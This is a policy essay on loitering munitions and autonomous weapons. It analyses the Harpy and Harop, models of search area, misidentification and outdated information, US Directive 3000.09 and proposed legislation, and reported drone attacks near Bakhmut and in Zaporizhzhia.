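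Almost all documented combat use involves the Harop. In April 2016, during fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used it against six Armenian military targets, including artillery, air-defense systems, a runway and a bus full of volunteers. Armenia's defense ministry said seven people on the bus died. SIPRI reports that Azerbaijan's forces apparently used the mode with an operator. Azerbaijan used Harops again in the 2020 war, destroying Armenian air-defense systems. Aero Corner's *The Best Kamikaze Drones in the World* reports that India used Harops in May 2025, but it describes the Harop as a drone that waits for a radar to switch on, so this source is weak evidence of how India used them.

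IAI claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" for the Harpy. Watts and Bode's catalog records no combat use of it, and their report says it is unclear whether anyone has fielded such systems in an autonomous mode. Israel may have used the Harpy without announcing it. The Harpy is the weapon experts most often cite as a working example of an autonomous weapon system, but there is no public record of its hits, misses or mistaken attacks. The case for its safety therefore rests on its design and on what a radar signal can prove.

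Having an operator can widen the range of targets, as the bus in Nagorno-Karabakh shows. No engineer could write a reliable target profile for a bus carrying soldiers, and a Harpy would not have attacked it, but an operator with a camera could select it. Being able to choose targets lets operators spare a radar beside a hospital, but it also lets them attack far more kinds of things, some of which they will misjudge.

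### Has the Harpy lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts think weapons like the Harpy have changed how much human control governments regard as enough. No treaty defines the required amount, so in their view the standard comes largely from practice. Armies buy and use weapons, few people object, and that level of human control starts to look normal. Bode and Watts argue that loitering munitions have set such precedents since the 1980s without open acknowledgment or scrutiny.

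The early Harpy searched only for radars, but many newer munitions have a wider range of targets. Of the 24 munitions that Bode and Watts catalog, 14 have target profiles for attacking people and 18 have makers who advertise them for populated areas. Most manufacturers say that a person must approve each strike, but Bode and Watts found that many of the weapons seem able to select and attack targets without one. An operator under fire may trust whatever target the system proposes, and an army in trouble may use the autonomous capability it already owns.

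Manufacturers can change how they describe a weapon's autonomy. Bode and Watts recount in a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross that the Turkish company STM used to advertise its Kargu-2 munition as having "both autonomous and manual modes". In 2021, a United Nations panel appeared to describe the munition's use in Libya as an attack by a lethal autonomous weapon. STM then insisted that an operator performs the munition's missions in full.

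The argument is convincing about the spread from radars to people, but weaker on the claim that human control has declined, which requires control to have been greater in the past. The crews of the older CAPTOR mine and anti-ship Tomahawk could not intervene after launch either. IAI itself moved from a weapon with no operator to one with an operator. In 2017, SIPRI could identify only four operational loitering munitions that could attack completely autonomously, all of them Israeli, and three governments had cancelled rival projects partly over this issue. Bode and Watts wrote in their 2023 post that loitering munitions did not then appear to be in use as autonomous weapons.

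They could fairly answer that buying a weapon is also a practice. At least four foreign governments acquired the Harpy, and Taiwan planned to build 104 munitions that look very much like it. In 2017 SIPRI expected a large majority of states and outside experts to find most existing systems with autonomous functions unproblematic, and it urged diplomats to work out why. That is close to what Bode and Watts mean by a precedent without scrutiny.

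The usual reply, much like Deveraux's, is that a human still makes the decision, but earlier. According to Scharre, whom Bode and Watts quote, the person who launches a Harpy decides to destroy any enemy radars within a certain area and period, and the munition chooses the particular radar.

How much a commander decides by authorizing an attack in advance depends on the class of target. A commander who authorizes attacks on missile-guidance radars in an empty desert between 02:00 and 04:00 has decided almost everything that matters about what the munition will hit. A commander who sets the area, time and class for attacks on "people carrying rifles" in a town has decided very little, since a person with a rifle may be a police officer, a hunter or a soldier trying to surrender. A government that accepts the Harpy because a human chose the area, time and class has accepted a reason that also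 covers the rifle order. The precedent is much narrower if the government accepts the Harpy because a radar signal is unusually good evidence and the surroundings are empty.

Bode and Watts's recommendations are not quite consistent about whether the Harpy may be used autonomously in a desert. They want states to confirm that a person must assess each specific targeting decision in real time, which would rule out the Harpy's autonomous mode everywhere. But they also want to keep loitering munitions that function as autonomous weapons out of populated areas and to limit how long and how widely these weapons may search, which would be unnecessary if no such use were allowed.

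## How longer flight and wider sensors enlarge what is authorized

The longer a weapon can search, the more an order to attack any air-defense radar permits. Scharre's *Army of None* compares two weapons that attack these radars. The American HARM, a radar-homing missile, has a range of at least 90 kilometers and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometers per hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. That is too short to search for a target, so an aircrew has to fire it at a particular radar. The first Harpy could fly for two and a half hours and cover up to 500 kilometers, so its crew could launch it without knowing where any radar was.

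Some newer munitions stay airborne much longer, including the current Harpy, which can fly for nine hours. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, put a squadron of long-range attack drones called LUCAS into service in December 2025 (CENTCOM, *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East*, 2025). The manufacturer has not published detailed specifications for LUCAS, so *SpektreWorks LUCAS* (Parsch, 2025) gives those of the company's FLM 136 target drone, which is probably very similar.

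| Weapon | Flight time | Distance | Area under a sensor 2 km wide (invented width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | 90 km | 180 km² |
| First Harpy | 2.5 hours | 500 km | 1,000 km² |
| Current Harpy | 9 hours | About 1,080 km (9 hours at 120 km/h) | 2,160 km² |
| LUCAS (figures for the FLM 136) | 6 hours | 650 km | 1,300 km² |

The last column shows how much ground each weapon could cover, not how anyone uses it. HARM flies at one radar and does not search. Newdick (2026) reported in *U.S. Military's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* that the LUCAS drones US forces fired at Iran in 2026 lacked the autonomy software the Pentagon is now adding.

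Published figures also vary. The Air Force Armament Museum's *AGM-88 HARM* lists a range of just over 30 miles (48 kilometers) and a top speed of 1,417 miles per hour, which would mean a flight of little more than a minute. An online reference page, *IAI Harpy*, lists an endurance of only two hours and a range of 200 kilometers for the first Harpy. By any of these figures, the Harpy can fly for hours, compared with minutes for HARM.

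By Scharre's numbers, the first Harpy munition flies 33 times as long as the HARM missile but covers less than six times the distance, because it is much slower. Switching from HARM to the Harpy therefore increases the age of the commander's information proportionally more than it increases the area searched.

### Area searched and mistakes made

Bode and Watts argue that as loitering munitions fly farther and longer, it becomes harder to predict where, when and against whom they will use force. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much harder:

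- *A* = *w* × *v* × *t*, up to a maximum of *B*
- *E* = *A* × *d* × *p*

Here *A* is the area searched, *w* the width of ground the sensor covers, *v* the munition's speed, *t* the time it spends searching and *B* the size of the engagement box. *E* is the expected number of wrong identifications, which depends on *d*, the number of objects per square kilometer that resemble targets, and *p*, the chance that the munition mistakes a given one for a target. For a munition that hunts radars, these objects might be civilian radars on boats or at airports.

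Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sensor covers a width of 2 kilometers, the munition flies at 180 kilometers per hour, each square kilometer contains 0.02 similar objects (one per 50 square kilometers), and the error rate is 1% per object. In 4.5 minutes the munition searches 27 square kilometers and makes 0.0054 wrong identifications on average, or about one every 185 flights. In 2.5 hours it searches 900 square kilometers and makes 0.18, or about one every five or six flights. The error rate per object is 1% in both cases, so a test that measured only this rate would not reveal the difference.

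Engineers can widen a sensor by making it cover a broader strip of ground, which raises *w*. Doubling the width has the same effect on *E* as doubling the flight time. They can also make the sensor detect more kinds of objects, which often raises *d*. The defense publisher Janes describes a Turkish design that replaces the Kargi munition's radar receiver with a camera, so that it can scan a wide area and attack a wider range of targets. IAI advertises the Mini Harpy, which has both a radar receiver and a camera, as able to search for and engage targets "of all types" automatically.

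A camera used to find military trucks will also detect many civilian ones. If there is one similar civilian truck per square kilometer, instead of 0.02 similar radars, the expected number of wrong identifications in 2.5 hours rises from 0.18 to 9. To bring that number back to 0.18, engineers would have to cut the error rate from 1% to 0.02%.

The model counts wrong identifications, which can outnumber wrong attacks because a munition with one warhead can attack only once and may find a real target first. It spreads objects that resemble targets evenly over the ground, although in practice they gather along roads and in towns. It also assumes that the munition never searches the same ground twice and that it starts searching at launch, although the flight to the box uses up part of its endurance.

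Assuming a fixed error rate is perhaps the worst simplification. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* cites a demonstration in which researchers put a little tape on a 35-mile-per-hour speed limit sign and fooled a Tesla into accelerating to 85. An enemy who understands a weapon's sensor can fool it in a similar way with decoys, and the error rate measured on a test range would then be far too low.

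### How quickly information goes out of date

Even if the munition identifies every object correctly, people may arrive near the target after the commander's last update. In C4ISRNET's *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war*, Scharre compares this with the Battle of New Orleans, which American and British troops fought because news of peace had not reached them. He estimates that a cruise missile may strike about 90 minutes after the human decision. A loitering munition can strike at any time until its authority or fuel runs out.

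If civilians arrive near a target at random, at an average rate of λ times an hour, the chance that none has arrived after *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). At a rate of 0.2 arrivals an hour, or one every five hours (again an invented figure), that chance is 95% after 15 minutes but only 30% after six hours.

Time *T* is measured from when someone last checked the area, which may be well before launch. If the commander in the invented order last had reliable news at midnight and the munition attacks at 03:40, the chance that nobody has arrived is about 48%, even though the time window opened only at 02:00.

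This model assumes that people who arrive never leave. If each group stays for an hour on average, the chance that nobody is there at a given moment settles at about 82%, however long the munition flies. The 30% figure applies to families who shelter in a barn and stay the night. Arrivals are also rarely random. A road may be empty at 03:00 and busy at 07:00, so extending a window past dawn could add far more risk than extending it by the same number of hours at night. Refugees tend to arrive together, and a target can move to where civilians already are, as when a radar crew moves into a village.

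The model also treats every kind of change as an arrival of civilians, but surrenders and ceasefires would each have their own rate. An arrival doesn't always make an attack unlawful, but it does mean the commander approved the attack without knowing about the arrival.

### Why commanders want the extra hours

Commanders have good reason to use long endurance despite these risks, because they often do not know where the target will be. The US Army plans to use LUCAS against enemy warships and ballistic missiles, according to *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). At the FLM 136's cruising speed of 137 kilometers per hour, a flight of 650 kilometers takes about four hours and 45 minutes. A missile truck that drives off at 40 kilometers per hour when the drone takes off could be 190 kilometers away by then. The commander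 can send the drone to the old position, where it will probably find nothing, or let it search. Searching would use fuel, so the drone would have to launch from closer than its full range.

Price also affects whether a commander will fire on scant evidence. Bryan McGrath disliked doing so with the anti-ship Tomahawk because he worried about wasting one of a few expensive missiles. Scharre expected reusable drones to remove this worry, because they can bring unused weapons home. A munition cheap enough to waste does much the same. LUCAS costs about $35,000, while a modern missile can cost more than $1 million. If only one flight in ten finds a target, the commander spends about $350,000 on drones for each target found, compared with at least $10 million on such missiles.

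Once launched, a munition that cannot land wastes its remaining fuel if it stops searching. Staff who have to decide how long an authorization lasts may therefore simply choose the length of the flight. They have less reason to do this with the few loitering munitions that can land and refuel.

A low price also creates demand for more capable software, because cheap drones often miss. Brandon Tseng, president of Shield AI, which supplies the new LUCAS software, told Newdick that a drone is no longer cheap if it takes 10 or 20 to destroy one target. Tseng said the company's software had raised the share of drones that hit in Ukraine from one in ten to ten in ten, though this figure comes from the company selling the software. Shield AI promises that LUCAS will be able to "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield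 AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026), although one operator will command the swarm.

Tseng also said that a human always makes the moral decision to use lethal force, and that the software then helps carry it out, as with a cruise missile. The comparison is fair for a fixed target, but a LUCAS flying 650 kilometers takes about three times as long as Scharre's estimate for a cruise missile, so more can change after the decision. Newdick reports that the operator can redirect the swarm at any time, and some of the drones carry satellite terminals for this purpose. If jamming blocks the satellite link, the operator may be unable to change the decision made at launch.

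Targets that hide give commanders perhaps the strongest reason to want endurance. An IAI executive, Boaz Levy, told Janes that the Mini Harpy needs no precise reference point because it waits in the air for the target to appear. Suppose a radar crew switches on at random, once every three hours on average, and the munition always notices. This rate is invented, and the table compares it with the arrival rate for civilians used above:

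| Time | Chance that the radar has transmitted | Chance that no civilians have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8% | 95% |
| 2.5 hours | 57% | 61% |
| 6 hours | 86% | 30% |
| 9 hours | 95% | 17% |

The same formula produces both columns. Extending the window from six hours to nine raises the chance of catching the radar by 9 percentage points, but the chance that the surroundings are still empty falls by almost half. Most of the benefit comes early, so a commander who uses all nine hours because there is enough fuel accepts a lot of risk for a small gain.

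Designers can add endurance with ordinary technology. *Russian gasoline-powered drone spotted on the front lines* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that a Russian loitering drone used a gasoline engine instead of its electric motor, which extends its range but makes it louder. Newer munitions do not always fly longer, in part because soldiers have to carry some of them. AeroVironment's *2025 Product Catalog* (2026) lists portable anti-armor munitions that fly for only about 40 or 50 minutes. The Mini Harpy also has far less endurance than the current Harpy.

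### Better sensors and smaller boxes

The US Navy chose a better sensor instead of a longer flight to deal with crews that switch off their radars. HARM's successor, the AARGM, has a seeker that uses more than one kind of sensor, according to NAVAIR's *AARGM*. One is the missile's own small radar, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AGM-88 HARM* explains, so the missile can still look for an air-defense radar that has gone silent. The attack is over in minutes, so the commander's information has little time to go out of date. But the aircrew still needs to know roughly where the target is and fly within range of it.

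Better sensors can also make long searches safer. In the first model, going from 4.5 minutes to 2.5 hours multiplies the area by 33, so cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.03% would offset the larger area. A second sensor can achieve this, but only if the software requires both to agree. Suppose a radar receiver wrongly accepts 1% of similar objects, a camera wrongly accepts 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. A munition that attacks only when both sensors match will wrongly accept 0.05% of similar objects, while one that attacks when either matches will wrongly accept about 6%. Over 900 square kilometers, the expected number of wrong identifications is 0.009 if both must match and 1.07 if either is enough. A buyer who knows only that a munition has two sensors cannot tell which figure is closer to its actual performance.

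Neither arrangement does much to protect people who arrive near a real target, unless designers also make the munition detect people and hold fire when it finds them.

A tight engagement box limits the area searched, however long the munition can fly. The invented order's box covers 600 square kilometers, which the munition in the first example would search in an hour and 40 minutes. The expected number of wrong identifications stays at 0.12 whether the munition flies for two hours or nine. A box of 60 square kilometers would reduce this to 0.012. Some munitions already enforce such limits on their own. AeroVironment's catalog lists a mode that keeps the munition inside planned boundaries and another that works without a radio link. Designers can also keep a weapon from attacking on the way to its box. The American Harpoon anti-ship missile can fly with its seeker off until it reaches a chosen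 point, so it passes other ships without attacking them.

The limit on mistakes holds only if the objects in the box stay the same and the munition classifies each one the same way every time. If new trucks keep driving through, or if the sensor can misread the same truck on each new pass, mistakes keep accumulating after the munition has covered the whole box. With a new chance of error on every pass, nine hours would produce 0.65 wrong identifications even in the smallest box. Information also goes out of date just as quickly with a box, so the commander also needs either a short time window or a look at the area just before launch.

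Drawing a small box also requires a good idea of where the target is. A commander who knows that a radar is on a particular hill can authorize an attack on that hill for ten minutes and has little use for a munition that flies for nine hours. Attacking radars that could be anywhere in a province requires both a long flight and a large box.

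## The United States directive on autonomy in weapon systems

American policy requires a weapon that searches for its own targets to have limits on both time and area, but it sets no maximum flight time or engagement box size. The requirement is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal rules for developing and using these weapons. The first version was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The current one, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023.

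Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, credits the United States as the first country to publish such a detailed policy. But the directive applies only to the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones. The department can also change the directive without a vote in Congress, because it isn't a law.

### Which weapons need senior approval

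The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It excludes cyber operations, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, unexploded ordnance and mines. Excluding mines leaves a large gap, because a mine can wait without contact for far longer than any drone can fly. If the Navy built the submarine-hunting CAPTOR mine today, the directive would apparently not cover it.

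The directive's central standard is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Semi-autonomous weapons go through the ordinary purchasing process. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

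In the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment when the weapon is used as planned, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, they check the test results, the training and the legal review. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt, mainly those that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks while an operator supervises. The invented munition would not be exempt because its order names a target class, and under the 2023 definitions a general class of targets does not count as a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

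Approval also covers only the weapon the officials reviewed. If the Army replaced the munition's radar receiver with a camera and loaded a target profile for trucks, the new targets would require a new review.

It is unclear how often these reviews happen. Human Rights Watch cites a department spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. In January 2023 an official would not tell campaigners whether any weapon had gone through one. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, which Scharre describes as effectively an escape clause.

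### The limits on time and area

The most important clause for advance authorization requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other relevant constraints that are consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

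The 2012 version of this clause limited only time. The addition of area was one of several changes in 2023:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, such as one formation of tanks |
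| Changes to an approved weapon | No specific rule on new approval | New review if the changes are substantial |
| Semi-autonomous weapons that lose communications | An explicit design rule | No explicit rule |
| Who can request a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |

Scharre reads the new clause as barring the department from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Human Rights Watch, which is otherwise critical of the directive, welcomes the geographic limit.

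Scharre's reading is right, but the clause rules out very little. The limits only have to match the commander's intentions, and a commander may intend a nine-hour search of a whole province. The current Harpy could probably comply because its search area is preloaded, but a munition that kept searching until it found a radar, with no limit on where it went, could not.

The clause limits which targets the munition can attack near the end of a time window. If the invented munition needed 40 seconds to dive, as a Harpy might, it would have to start by 03:59:20 to finish by 04:00. Its software should therefore ignore a radar that switches on at 03:59:40.

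The directive also leaves open how reliably a weapon must stay within its limits. Scharre calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". Under the 2023 definition of failure, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The 1996 land mine protocol, by contrast, states how many scattered anti-personnel mines may fail to destroy themselves. The directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but contains no figures.

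### Seeking input without a link

A weapon that cannot finish within its limits must stop or ask an operator, but jamming may prevent it from reaching one. It could try to regain contact by climbing or flying back. Suppose the invented munition is 120 kilometers from a ground antenna 10 meters high, and only the curve of the Earth blocks the signal. By the rule for radio line of sight, it would have to climb to about 675 meters, where enemy radars could detect it more easily. Climbing might not help against a jammer near the target. If the munition instead had to fly back 30 kilometers and return, both at 120 kilometers per hour, the trip would take half an hour of its two-hour window.

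If neither works, the munition must terminate the engagement. The directive does not cover what an armed aircraft should do next, so the order has to specify whether the aircraft keeps searching, destroys itself or crashes in a chosen place.

The directive requires a weapon to stop or request input only when it cannot complete an engagement within its limits, so losing the link does not by itself trigger this requirement. If the invented munition lost contact at 02:10 and found a radar inside the box at 03:40, it could attack without further input and still comply. Losing satellite navigation would be more likely to stop it, because it might then be unable to confirm that it was inside the box.

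It is also unclear whether the intentions that count are the commander's at launch or those after headquarters cancels the bombers at 02:45. A commander who wants the authorization to end when messages stop must add a separate condition, such as allowing an attack only within 30 minutes of the last message from headquarters.

### What happened to the rule on lost communications

The 2012 directive had an explicit rule about losing contact, but it applied only to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as a missile on a remotely operated drone. Designers had to ensure that if communications failed or degraded, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorized person had not already selected. For example, the missile could continue toward a tank its operator had selected, but could not select another target itself.

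This sentence is not in the 2023 text, though much of its effect remains. A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which its designers intend it to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone designed to choose its own targets once jamming cuts the link has such a mode, so it needs senior approval. Commanders also need approval to modify an exempt weapon to work this way. The 2012 rules would also have required senior approval for a drone with this design.

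The department dropped a specific instruction to engineers about what must not happen when the link fails. The 2023 exemption depends on what designers *intend* a weapon to do, and a drone that picks a new target because of a software fault is not doing what they intended. Such a fault would come under the general duty to minimize failures, whose listed causes include jamming and degraded communications. But the old sentence would have been worth keeping, because a tester could turn it directly into a test by cutting the link and checking whether the drone attacked anything new.

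### How much judgment is "appropriate"?

Human Rights Watch's main complaint about the wording is that neither version of the directive defines an appropriate level of human judgment or specifies who determines it. A commander who studies fresh images for an hour and one who approves an order in ten seconds could both claim to have met the standard.

Just Security describes a 2016 statement in which the US Mission to the United Nations said the standard is deliberately flexible, because the right level of human judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a staff planning a strike on a radar may have all day. Requiring the same level of judgment in both cases would either leave the ship undefended or demand very little of the staff.

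This is a good reason not to set one level for every weapon, but each weapon could still have its own minimum. The reviewing officials already have to decide whether a particular design allows enough judgment for its expected use. They could publish the minimum, or at least include it in the instructions for commanders. For the invented munition, the minimum might be that someone must check recent images of the whole box no more than an hour before launch. Without such a rule, the officials who approve a weapon decide what is appropriate for its design, and commanders decide for each use.

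The 2023 revision also removed several references to "control". An official told Human Rights Watch and other groups that the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The difference is considerable for a weapon whose communications are jammed, because a commander can exercise a great deal of judgment before launch and have no control afterward.

Human Rights Watch is less convincing on the new definition of an "unintended engagement". It fears that the department will now count only attacks on the wrong target as failures and ignore other unintended harm. But the definition still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so an attack that hit the intended radar but killed too many people nearby could count as an unintended engagement.

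### The position in December 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. Press coverage through early December shows no sign of a new version, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force, although the department could have finished a revision without announcing it.

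While the update was pending, a Defense Department official told reporters that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 text does not require this, and it sets out how officials can approve fully autonomous weapons. The official's statement is true only if "in the loop" includes a person who launched the weapon hours earlier.

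The Pentagon is preparing a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials plan to nominate a commander by January 7 and have the command ready for initial operations by October 1, 2027.

Congress may put parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense authorization bill on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require systems to:

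- allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or stop an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection.

The draft would also write the existing review process into law, set criteria for testing and create a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's test office would have to make sure systems work against adversaries who adapt, although the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS reports that it does not specify what that judgment would involve.

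A jammed munition would have difficulty providing most of the functions on this list. Nobody can supervise it, stop it or receive its monitoring data. It can record why it chose a target, but the explosion will probably destroy the record unless the munition transmits it first. If the law required only that a weapon be built with these functions, a munition with a working radio would comply even when jamming made the radio useless. If the functions had to be available during every attack, the law would prohibit the invented order. Legislators should make clear which requirement they mean.

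*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate version was still a committee draft. Congress had probably not finished the bill by the end of November, since a Pentagon memo of November 30 still allowed that Congress might not pass legislation for the new command, which the Senate draft also covers.

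Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that a possible update to the directive worried him less, because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions about force into law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule for particular operations, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. The group argues that with less time, an operator may approve whatever the machine proposes.

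Five seconds may be enough to notice an obvious mistake on a screen, but it is far too short to find out whether families are sheltering near a radar. The rule also depends on a communications link, since a delay of any length makes no difference if the operator cannot see the target or send an answer. The invented order would therefore need a waiver, and once a commander granted one, the minimum delay would no longer protect anyone. The proposal might still be useful because somebody would have to justify the exception. The group recognizes the difficulty, describing lost communications as both the strongest case for autonomy and the situation in which no human can correct an error.

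### Stating what must be true before each action

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed a more technical approach in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. Designers would state what must be true before a weapon may take each kind of action, instead of prescribing how long a person must think. Navigating might require only a rough position, and tracking a target might require a working sensor. An attack might require an accurate position, agreement between two sensors and no protected site nearby.

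Oktenli is mainly concerned with how a weapon regains permission to attack when conditions improve. Suppose a munition loses its data link and satellite navigation, correctly stops itself from attacking, and then receives one good position reading. If its software immediately restores permission, an enemy could control when the weapon fires by switching a jammer on and off. Oktenli proposes that a weapon should lose permission at once but regain it only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, another source has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh input. If the target track or the software version then changes, the old permission should not carry over.

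Testers could check such a rule quite precisely. Suppose an attack requires 60 seconds of uninterrupted good navigation, and a jammer runs for 10 seconds in every minute. The gaps between jamming last only 50 seconds, so the munition should never regain permission. If the jammer runs for 10 seconds in every 90, the gaps last 80 seconds, and the munition should have permission only for the last 20 seconds of each. An earlier attack would fail the test. If the software instead restored permission as soon as the jamming stopped, the munition could attack throughout every gap.

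An enemy could satisfy the 60-second rule by broadcasting a steady false position for more than a minute, so the munition should also check its position against an independent source, such as inertial navigation.

Slow recovery also has a military disadvantage. In the first test, a jammer that runs for only a sixth of the time protects every radar in the area. Oktenli anticipates the objection that enemies will jam continuously to create a sanctuary, and replies that letting a weapon attack on bad evidence would not defeat the jamming. A munition barred from attacking could still follow a target, change position or relay data. It could also remain authorized to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors still worked. This answer is reasonable, but it means that some radars will survive.

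The proposal would make many bounds testable, including position, time, sensor agreement and the state of the link. It cannot do this for facts the munition cannot detect, such as a ceasefire or the cancellation of the bombers, but designers can sometimes substitute something measurable. For example, a weapon can check how old a commander's information is, though not whether it is still correct. If the invented order required news of the area less than two hours old, a munition whose commander last had reliable news at midnight could not attack at 03:40. Testers could confirm that it held fire, though not that two hours was the right limit.

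## Two drone attacks without a radio link: Bakhmut in 2024 and Zaporizhzhia in 2026

In two widely reported cases from the war in Ukraine, drones with no link to an operator apparently chose their own targets and killed people. Ukrainian quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) reportedly killed two Russian soldiers near the eastern city of Bakhmut in 2024. A Russian drone killed three civilians in the southeastern city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Neither army has published its orders, so outsiders know about the bounds set on these attacks only from a drone maker's interview in the first case and from wreckage in the second.

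### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described the first attack to New Scientist in June 2026, about two years after it happened. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) gives most of the details. As a one-off test, a crew sent ten quadcopters to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in an autonomous setting called "Terminator Mode". Software on each drone searched for targets and attacked them. Nobody could watch video from the drones or send them commands. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two deaths.

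The clearest limit was on where the drones could look for targets. According to Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, they searched inside a defined area, though its size is not public.

The limit on time is less clear. Wilkins writes in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* that the drone was designed to circle for roughly 10 minutes before the attack mode began. That would be an odd use of a small battery, so the 10 minutes may have been the flight to the front. At 40 kilometers per hour, a plausible speed for a quadcopter, a 10-minute flight would put the launch crew nearly 7 kilometers from the area. Either way, small quadcopters rarely fly for an hour, so the battery would have ended the search even if the crew had set no time window.

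The target class hardly limited the attack. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed", but the software must have recognized only certain kinds of objects, since otherwise the drone would have attacked trees too. The reported results suggest that it recognized people and vehicles. A class that includes every person in the area is even broader than "people carrying rifles", because it also covers unarmed civilians who never left.

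Two soldiers and a truck is also a modest result for ten drones. If each hit took one drone, the other seven hit nothing that the inspecting crews noticed. They may have missed, found no target before their batteries ran down, or hit something that nobody found. The people who launched them had no video, so they could not tell which.

### One man's account

Nearly all the public evidence for the Bakhmut test comes from Kokhanovskyy's statements. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, describes them as the only evidence of the killings so far. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably never will.

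Kokhanovskyy is in a good position to know about such a test, but a story about drones that leave everything dead is also good advertising for his company. Smith describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy game entrepreneur who now has a drone startup. He is building an air-defense battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to loosen its rules on autonomous targeting. On the other hand, the story embarrasses a government whose stated policy is to keep a human in control, and he told it at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy hosted.

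The evidence that the quadcopters killed anyone is weaker than the evidence that the test took place. The piloted drones arrived after the attack, so their crews saw only the aftermath and had to infer the cause. Artillery and ordinary drones also kill soldiers near a front line. Attributing the two bodies and the damaged truck to the quadcopters would require images of the same ground from just before the launch, or wreckage beside the bodies. Kokhanovskyy may have had such evidence, but he has not made it public.

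Later accounts present the killings as more certain than the evidence allows. Wilkins's headline calls them confirmed, and OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes them as the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. Both rely on the same interview, so they add no evidence. The test probably took place, but the death toll is an estimate from one person with a stake in the matter, and it is unclear what the software could recognize.

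### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

Much more physical evidence exists for the attack in Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times published an investigation of it on August 24, 2026, based on the findings of Ukrainian air-defense commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes those findings:

- The drones had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
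- The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.
- The drones carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and image recognition, and that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The data on the computer was unencrypted. Investigators found images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course.
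- They also found code that, in their view, showed which kinds of objects engineers had trained the software to recognize and attack.

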